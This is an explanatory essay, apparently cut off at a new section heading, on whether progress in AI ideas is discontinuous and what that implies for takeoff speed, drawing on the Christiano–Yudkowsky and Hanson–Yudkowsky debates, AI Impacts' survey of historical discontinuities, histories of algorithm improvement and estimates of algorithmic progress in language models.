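# Discontinuous progress in AI ideas and what it implies for takeoff speed

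## The question, and how a discontinuity is measured

Progress in a technology is discontinuous when a new result is far above what extrapolation from earlier results would have predicted. The term is used in a dispute about how AI will transform the world. One camp expects gradual progress, with each generation of systems doing somewhat more than the last and noticeable economic effects years before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. The other expects a few discoveries to produce most of the progress toward that level, perhaps in months or less. Much of the argument depends on what "progress" refers to, since ideas, scores on a task and the economy can advance at different rates.

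A 2021 comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, made the distinction explicit. The thread was under a dialogue between Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expects mostly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expects abrupt change. A commenter asked Christiano why the jumps that come from inventing new algorithms should average out before they reach the level at which AI becomes transformative. A better algorithm often changes how the running time grows with the size n of the problem. Going from n³ to n², for example, cuts the work about a thousandfold at n = 1,000.

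Christiano answered that such jumps are rare at the problem sizes people actually run, even in fields with few researchers and little money. He thought that in combinatorial optimisation, convex optimisation and graph algorithms, people usually find a decent algorithm quite quickly and then improve it slowly. He allowed exceptions for extremely niche problems and for cases where a strict requirement turns a modest gain into a large one. For example, if a user needs a solution guaranteed to be at least 90% as good as the best possible, raising the guarantee from 87% to 92% makes the algorithm usable.

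Christiano also guessed that about 10% of the progress on problems people care about, measured in logarithms, comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement. Measuring in logarithms means counting factors instead of units, so going from 1 to 10 counts for as much as going from 10 to 100. If a field's programs became a million times faster over some decades, his split would mean that jumps sped them up by a factor of about 4 and smooth improvements by a factor of about 250,000. He said that his knowledge of algorithms was not deep, and the terms of his guess are imprecise. The share from jumps shrinks with a stricter standard for which problems people care about, and the size of step that counts as smooth depends on how many people work on the problem.

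The commenter offered sorting algorithms as a counterexample, but then agreed that performance on a task moves much more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. That left the questions of whether ideas themselves are discontinuous, and whether a fairly good version of transformative AI would quickly follow the idea for it. If the answer to both is yes, a smooth performance curve up to today is little assurance that progress will stay smooth after the next big idea. If good versions come slowly, people outside the laboratory will get some warning, even if the idea arrives suddenly.

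### From idea to economic effect

The exchange implies a chain with four links. An idea is a new method or principle that a competent researcher could build on after hearing about it, such as the Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's language models. A working version is the first implementation that does its task well enough to compete with existing methods. Task performance is how well the best available system does a defined task at a given date. AI researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Economic effect is how output, prices and jobs change once people use the system.

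Each step along the chain takes resources, and in modern AI a large part of these is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines compute and ideas in a single quantity, "effective compute", which is the amount of compute times the quality of the algorithms. In this framework, a new idea multiplies a quantity that is already rising with spending. If developers were quadrupling their training compute every year, an idea that doubled the quality of the algorithms would add as much effective compute as six months of that growth, and would barely show on a graph covering many years. The slides also distinguish how quickly AI's capabilities improve around the human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows.

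A small advance at one link can also produce a jump at the next, and an advance can have little effect further down the chain. In a written conversation with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the ability, or even a tenth of the impact. By his account, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while its predecessor was not. Yet he judged that neither had much affected the real world, because designing a vaccine already took only a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic.

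### Takeoff, and a test for its speed

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes radically transformative AI from the rest of this category and asks whether a period of merely transformative AI has to come first. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as a human to transforming the world, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens.

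In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for slow takeoff in a different sense. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier complete four-year doubling.

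Both outcomes are extreme by present standards. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has sustained in modern times. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked whether anything faster than slow takeoff would be unprecedented. He looked for periods in which world output doubled in n years without ever having doubled in 4n years before. He found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the estimates for such early dates are sparse.

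The test measures speed, so a curve can fail it without a single jump. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is held at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output reaches 1, because total output then goes from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, and the economy grew from 1.01 to 2. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output more than makes up the difference, so takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by only about 12% over the previous four years. Takeoff is then fast, even though AI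 output has grown exponentially at a constant rate throughout.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection to the test. He told Christiano that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep output from rising as fast as the underlying technology improved. If he is right, a graph of output would give no warning, whether ideas had come in jumps or steadily.

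### Counting a jump in years

To say that a result is a discontinuity one needs a measure, a trend and a way to express the gap between them. AI Impacts expresses it in years of past progress gained at once. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and a new result stands eight times above the trend. Eight is three doublings, three doublings normally take six years, and so six years of progress came at once. For any exponential trend with doubling time T,

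years gained = T × log₂(observed value ÷ expected value).

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in a straight-line trend by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, rather than a noisy, unpredictable one.

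Measuring discontinuities in years of progress matters for AI because the faster a field improves, the larger a jump must be to count. In a field that doubles every twenty years, a result 41% above trend is a ten-year discontinuity. In a field that doubles every six months, a result must be about a million times the trend value. A large idea can therefore improve a fast-moving technology without producing a ten-year discontinuity, so the absence of such discontinuities is weaker evidence that progress comes in small steps than it seems.

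A jump in level also differs from a change of slope, where the rate of progress rises and stays higher without a jump, and from progress that is steady but fast. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, along with three departures from that trend.

| Year | Old trend | Jump: eightfold in year 4, then the old pace | Change of slope: doubling every year from year 4 | Fast throughout: doubling every six months |
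|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 256 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 32 | 256 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 12 | 64 | 512 | 1,024 | 16,777,216 |

The jump produces a six-year lead that never grows. The change of slope produces no lead at first, but it catches up with the jump in year 10 and stays ahead from then on. The fast curve outpaces the others but contains no discontinuity, because each point lies exactly where you would expect from extrapolating the earlier ones.

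All of this has happened in real technologies. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), the land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year just before jet-propelled cars appeared and by 164 afterwards. Yet measured against one straight line through all the records, it never jumped by as much as ten years of progress. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. High-temperature superconductors brought both a jump of 140 years in 1987 and a rise in the pace of improvement from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

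### How the choice of data changes the verdict

The same event can be a huge jump on one measure and not show up on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the product of bandwidth and distance, which measures how much information a technology carries and how far. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that bends upward ever more steeply. The data for British warships fit a hyperbola rather well.

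The measured size of a discontinuity also depends on the interval between observations. In the table's change-of-slope example, someone who measures in year 4 and not again until year 10 expects 32, finds 256, and records a jump of six years. Someone who measures every year finds 8 in year 5, where the old trend gave about 5.7. That is a lead of one year, and after a couple of such surprises this person adopts the steeper trend. AI Impacts follows the same rule and starts a new trend at the third point of an apparently faster phase. Gaps in old records can distort the measurement even more. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of over a thousand years, but AI Impacts suspects that this is because it lacks data on what came before them.

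In AI, the missing data are often private. Christiano remarked in the 2021 thread that when a new system seems to appear suddenly, the usual cause is a big private project that has put in, for example, twenty person-years of effort before saying anything in public. People inside the project can see gradual progress where outsiders see a jump. Both views are correct, but the internal record is more useful for predicting what a laboratory will build next, while the public record is more useful for judging how much warning governments and competitors will get.

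The choice of systems to compare also matters. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote in a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. In her view, a sudden improvement partway through a training run matters only if the finished model beats its predecessor by an unusual margin. A determined person who is free to choose the measure, trend and data can nearly always find a graph on which a surprising result fits a straight line, or one on which a routine result is far above the line. Settling all three choices before the result comes in protects against this.

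### What past technologies show

AI Impacts designed its survey to test how easy it is to find large discontinuities in the history of technology, and it deliberately searched for them. AI Impacts says it gathered about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and personal contacts, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It also paid bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, according to the magazine Discover. It dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

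What remained was 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. These are the ten:

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2600 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
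| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
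| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the largest entry and the one people cite most in the AI debate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT would match one kilogram of each. Early explosives were within a factor of a few of each other, and progress from gunpowder onward was slow. Measured against an exponential trend, the "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 came about seven thousand years early. With a linear trend, or without the early gunpowder data, it still came more than three thousand years early, so it counts as a discontinuity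 even under the choices that disqualify the *Great Eastern*.

The jump in explosive power does not seem to have come with a sudden drop in its cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT at 1920 prices cost about $10,500 a ton. An early bomb of the Fat Man type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or about $111,000 with the expense of the Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. The comparison is rough and probably understates the relative cost of the older explosives, since the TNT figure covers only the explosive material and the nuclear figure covers more of the weapon. There is also no long series of prices from which to calculate a discontinuity. For a nuclear arsenal that the United States planned in 2013, the same page gives a cost of very roughly $400 a ton, so any fall in cost seems to have come after the jump in power.

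Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guessed that explosive power jumped because nuclear reactions store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with a gap of three orders of magnitude between the richest chemical store and the poorest nuclear one. This is simpler than the more obvious explanation, that a chain reaction needs a critical mass and does nothing useful below it. The gap bears directly on Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions, because an engineer in 1940 could not have built an explosive with a hundredth of Fat Man's power per kilogram. No material offers that. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about whether AI has a comparable gap between methods that generalise a little and methods that generalise to nearly everything.

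The survey gives only a rough base rate for AI, because it chose trends in which someone suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the survey's frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, but adds that it studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps in them. Trends averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. These discontinuities accounted for 16% of all logarithmic progress. That is close to the 10% that Christiano guessed for algorithms, though the two figures use different thresholds for a jump, and the way the survey chose its trends raises its figure.

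Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and they produced 73 of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Six trends came closer to measuring what people wanted from the product, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they produced only two discontinuities, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but the pattern favours Christiano's proviso about problems people care about. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly concludes that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on natural and desirable measures, so the initial probability assigned to any particular jump should be low. It then reviews reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, differs from other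 technologies, and finds them uncompelling, though "not decisively so".

Neither of the survey's two AI trends showed a discontinuity of ten years. One trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The ImageNet trend before AlexNet consisted of only two years of results.

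AI Impacts based these counts on breaks from past trends in graphs of results, not on ideas as such, and an important idea can appear without causing such a break. Penicillin, an example from the same survey, transformed the treatment of bacterial disease, but American deaths from syphilis show no ten-year discontinuity at its introduction or at any other time between 1916 and 2015.

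## Whether new ideas arrive in jumps

Whether ideas seem to arrive in jumps depends on what counts as a single idea, and there is no natural unit. The more finely people divide an advance, the smoother its history looks. The Transformer is one idea if they count neural-network architectures, but several if they count components, including attention and residual connections, which researchers were already using.

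The maximum subarray problem, a small programming problem with uses in genetics, shows how much this matters. The task is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the problem's history. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 and solved it by brute force, in about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he had a method that takes n² steps, and Shamos had one that takes n log n. In 1982 Kadane got it down to n. His simple method goes through the list once, keeping a running total that resets to zero whenever it turns negative, and records the highest total reached. The table shows how much each method gained, ignoring constant factors.

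| Method | Steps for a million numbers | Gain over the previous method | Longest list within a billion steps | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ (Grenander) | 10¹⁸ | – | 1,000 | – |
| n² (Grenander) | 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 32 |
| n log n (Shamos) | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000 | 40 million | 1,250 |
| n (Kadane) | 10⁶ | 20 | 1 billion | 25 |

Between 1977 and 1982, the number of steps needed for a list of a million numbers fell by a factor of a trillion. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a gain of about 30,000-fold from hardware over thirty years. The change looks like one leap if only the two dates are compared, but people who followed the work saw three separate improvements, with Grenander's n² method supplying half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Which improvement was the largest depends on the measure. Grenander's method saved the most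 steps on a million numbers, while Shamos's did the most to increase the longest list a computer can handle in a billion steps. By that second measure, the total gain is a millionfold instead of a trillionfold. List length is closer to what a user would have noticed, because nobody would have run brute force on a million numbers when it would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

The claim that ideas are discontinuous is trivially true if it means only that nobody has an idea until somebody does, but two more specific versions can be tested. One is that a few ideas supply most of a field's total gain, which people in the AI debate call lumpiness. This is false for a field whose gain comes from many small ideas. The other is that an idea turns up years before people who know the field would have expected it, which is false if several groups were about to find it anyway. An idea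 can be very large without being a surprise, since everybody may already be looking for it.

### Sorting

The commenter in the 2021 thread gave sorting as a counterexample. Insertion sort moves each item in turn into its place among those already sorted, which takes on the order of n² steps. Merge sort combines short sorted runs into longer ones. Each pass over the data halves the number of runs, so n items need about log₂ n passes of n steps each. Merge sort needs fewer steps by a factor of 50,000 for a million items (the same factor as in the table above), about 100 for a thousand items, and about 3 for ten.

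The gap between the two methods is real, but the dates don't show that anyone moved from one to the other. The commenter's history, taken from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, starts with the 1890 United States census. Herman Hollerith's machine read a punched card and opened one of 26 compartments for the operator to put it in. According to Knuth, this machine is the basis of radix sorting, which orders numbers one digit at a time. The work grows only with the number of items times the number of digits, so for short numbers radix sorting scales at least as well as merge sort. The history continues with a 1938 machine that merged ordered stacks of cards. In 1945 John von Neumann wrote down merge sort, and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down an insertion sort.

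The slow method and the fast one therefore reached computing in the same year, and operators of card machines already had a method that scaled well. Knuth's *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* surveys the machines in use before 1945. Most were electromechanical calculators, and one had electronic circuits limited by a mechanical memory. None could have held a million items, so the factor of 50,000 did not yet matter in practice.

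Even the date of radix sorting depends on what one counts as the idea. Suppose an operator has to sort cards by a three-digit number. Starting with the hundreds gives ten piles that each need sorting by tens, and soon there are a hundred piles to keep apart. Starting with the units, restacking the cards in order, and repeating this for the tens and then the hundreds takes only three passes. Hollerith's patent didn't specify which column to sort first. Knuth presumes that an anonymous machine operator found the trick of starting with the units, and the earliest mention he knows of is a passing remark in a 1930 article. Radix sorting therefore dates to 1890 if the idea is the machine, but if the idea is the trick, we can say only that it was in use by 1930.

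Merge sort also left little room for later methods to be faster. No method that works by comparing items can do fundamentally better than n log n, so later ones could only improve constant factors and memory use. Quicksort, a well-known later method, makes about 1.38 times as many comparisons as merge sort, according to the table in Open Data Structures' *Discussion and Exercises*. This history fits Christiano's view that people usually find a decent algorithm quickly and improve it slowly, but it fits his critics' view equally well, since nearly all of the possible gain over n² came from one idea.

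### A census of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson collected such histories for 113 "families" of algorithms, each containing all the methods that solve the same problem. They took the families from 57 textbooks and traced them through 1,137 research papers. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with problem size. On average, a family contained eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

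About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first method needed exponentially many steps and a later one did not. One example is finding the best layout for a binary search tree, a structure for looking up data. The naive method takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth found one that takes n³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to n log n, which is still the fastest known exact method. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth growth of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" of algorithms.

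Grouping the algorithms into families differently changes the counts but hardly affects these findings. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft, had 128 families, including one for sorting with 25 algorithms. The final version has a narrower family for sorting by comparison, with 18. The draft also found about 1.4 improvements per family and put the share of transformed families at 13%.

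Every improvement in the data is a jump because the counting rule excludes any other kind. If better engineering makes a program ten times faster without changing how its steps grow with n, the gain isn't counted. The data are therefore not a fair test on their own of Christiano's guess that about 10% of logarithmic progress comes from big jumps. A fairer test has to include some smooth progress, and hardware is the obvious source. According to the draft, hardware has improved about 50,000-fold since 1978. The last two columns below compound the median family's yearly gain over the 39 years from 1978 to 2017 and compare the result with that figure.

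| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year | Median gain over 39 years | Algorithms' share of the combined logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 10-fold | 17% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 230-fold | 33% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 15,000-fold | 47% |

Christiano's 10% looks somewhat low for small problems and much too low for very large ones. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out engineering gains; including them would reduce the share from jumps. It also counts hardware progress as progress on the problem, which Christiano may not have meant. More importantly, a single percentage, such as the median, describes few problems well, because the share from jumps is close to zero in about half of the families and close to 100% in the transformed 14%.

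His proviso about problems people care about also matters here. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method, which is a good baseline for a graph, but people may never have used it at the sizes in the table. The new algorithm can also be useless in practice, if its better growth rate comes with very large constant factors. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices has this problem, and Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of it or its successors. They checked for the problem by reconstructing full step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no difference overall.

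The big steps may also have come mostly in an early period. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the rate fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, the easy discoveries may have run out, or researchers may have moved to approximate methods. The data cannot separate these explanations, because Sherry and Thompson included only problems with an exact answer that an algorithm is guaranteed to find. That excludes nearly everything a modern AI system does. Recognising a face or continuing a paragraph has no provably correct answer, and a better method makes fewer errors or needs less training compute. The census therefore shows that ideas can arrive in very large jumps in a neighbouring field, but the claim that AI resembles that field needs a separate argument.

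### The dispute over lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this since 2008. Hanson thinks lumpiness determines whether one AI project could leave all the others behind. A team that makes a big enough advance might get far ahead, while teams that rely on small improvements stay close together. In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he pointed to a large literature finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. He thought computer science and AI had followed the same pattern so far. He accepted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions.

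Yudkowsky expected progress towards superhuman AI to depend mostly on a few deep insights. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that collects both men's statements from the debate, he thought "about ten" insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that only one or two of them might be important. He argued partly from evolution, attributing humans' ability to outcompete animals that have been refining their ways of life for millions of years longer to the architecture of the human mind. If architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, a small group might find them without a civilisation's worth of knowledge or hardware. He estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Hanson answered that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that the sizes of insights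 probably follow something like a power law.

If the sizes of insights follow a power law, the share of progress that comes from the largest ones depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose the fraction of insights larger than s is proportional to 1/s^α. The largest 1% of insights then supply a fraction 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total gain. With α = 2 that is 10%, close to Christiano's guess for algorithms. With α = 1.1 it is 66%, and Yudkowsky's picture is nearly right. Both distributions have many small insights and a few large ones, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept Hanson's description and still disagree about almost all of its implications.

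In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a new architecture had played better without centuries of accumulated Go knowledge. Hanson replied that one big research gain, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply is right if the earlier estimate rests on plenty of data, as it does for earthquakes. The record for AI is short, so a single large event should change the estimate more.

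Hanson also proposed a test that does not depend on picking examples. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He predicted that they would not be, though he did not measure machine learning separately in the post. He later noted that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field and not its size, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy it was, but he thought this unlikely. Citations probably do understate the largest differences, though, because a paper can cite the Transformer paper only once, however much it owes to it. A more basic objection, from the wiki page *Lumpiness*, is that citations are very unequal in every field, so AI could be no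 lumpier than other fields and still lumpy enough for one team to jump ahead.

Small insights can also produce a jump if they have to work together. A commenter under Hanson's post gave the atomic bomb as an example, since many of the improvements that led to it added nothing to the explosive yield until the complete set produced about 22 kilotons. *Lumpiness* compares this to adding a missing gear to a machine. Looking only at the size of each insight would miss such a jump, so evidence that most insights are small favours Hanson only if each one improves the system a little by itself.

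*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also tries to judge who was right, about fifteen years after the debate started. It credits Yudkowsky with doubting Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written facts that Hanson had thought promising, and with expecting AI to arrive before computer emulations of human brains. It credits Hanson with expecting AI architectures to converge and improvements to spread between projects, and above all with stressing computing power over new algorithms. It leans towards Hanson on the number of insights, because progress between versions of the GPT language models seemed to come from many small changes. Overall, it concludes that Hanson did a little better.

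Several commenters disputed the scoring. One would have given Yudkowsky the point on exchanging learned content between AI systems, since developers mostly retrain new models from scratch. Another rescored the debate and gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson one on compute, capital investment and large projects that sell to the world. A critic of the insight count argued that GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3 by no more than two real insights, plus far more compute and a lot of engineering. On this view, the first system to reach a new level is often full of hacks that later versions do not need, so a count that would find a hundred improvements at the time might find only two years later. The scorers also chose which parts of a 700-page record counted as predictions, so a narrow win for either side means little. Hanson's point on compute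 is firmer, because the following fifteen years would have badly surprised someone who believed in 2008 that a desktop would suffice.

### Whether ideas are in the air

How surprising an idea is and how large it is are separate questions. The best evidence on surprise is how often several people find the same idea independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of independent discovery, such as the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers attend to the problem. He added that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this hypothesis for at least a century and a half. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton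 as holding that discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining, and that in most of them the first person to publish forestalled the others.

Lists of this kind have the same weakness as the histories of algorithms. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what makes two ideas the same. A description as broad as "an electric lamp with a glowing filament" produces many co-discoverers, while a narrower one may leave a single inventor. The lists also include only cases of independent discovery, so they show that it happens but not how often.

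Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% reported that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If projects were on average half finished, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them at the same time. The figure for United States patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%.

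If most ideas have a 2–3% chance each year of being published by somebody else, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish a given one within twenty years. But most ideas are minor, and researchers concentrate on the ones that look important. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. For an important idea, Clancy uses an illustrative 10% annual chance of rediscovery, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody else finds it within twenty years.

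Isolated research communities provide a check on these estimates. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, the topics of scientific papers on the two sides steadily diverged. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly studied. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. It is less clear whether either side lacked the most important ideas, since the quality of American mathematics does not seem to have changed dramatically once the two communities were in contact.

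Independent discovery makes a large idea more predictable, but not smaller. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, according to an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), and the integrated circuit was still a large advance. A second inventor does shorten the first one's lead, which is the part of lumpiness that worried Hanson. But at Clancy's rate of 10% a year, a rival would need about six and a half years to have an even chance of finding an idea that its discoverer kept secret, which is a very long time in AI. The rate for a sought-after AI idea is probably higher because so many people are looking, but nobody has measured it.

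In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson suggests that decent ideas for better algorithms may always be plentiful, but that researchers cannot explore most of them until hardware improves. If so, forecasters could use the price of computing to partly predict when ideas will arrive. This can be tested, because algorithms that run in parallel should then improve faster than those that do not while parallel hardware keeps improving and progress in serial hardware slows.

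None of this helps with ideas whose importance becomes clear only after someone finds them. Clancy thinks these ideas are fragile because few people are looking for them, and if one researcher gives up, it may be decades before another tries. Such an idea can remain undiscovered long after the necessary knowledge exists. Its discovery may surprise specialists as much as everyone else, and the discoverer may have few rivals who are close to finding it too.

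## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from a few ideas

Researchers compare language-modelling methods by the training compute they save, because there is no exact count of steps to compare. If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen before. When methods don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply, so shares of the credit are again logarithmic. If one idea cuts compute by a factor of 100 and another by a factor of 10, the total gain is 1,000, and the larger idea gets two-thirds of the credit.

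Much of the later work responds to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a formula to test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, the loss depends on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of training text, and both become more effective at a constant rate each year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so better methods supplied a little over 40% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms.

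Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, though their data were consistent with anything from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. That left four-fifths to come from other sources, which seemed to support Hanson's view that most gains come from many small improvements.

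But the steady rate was built into the formula, so the fit cannot show that ideas arrived steadily. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, they found a pronounced speed-up for 2017, the year of the Transformer, and only slight ones for other years, but they had too little data to draw firm conclusions. They also noted that no comparison in their data directly shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, and that their extrapolation ignores the possibility that an innovation saves more at one scale than at another. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had already found a hint of this in image recognition. The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

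Other estimates of the overall rate are similar, but they don't show where the gain came from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found rates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times between six and eight months and argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

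### Removing one component at a time

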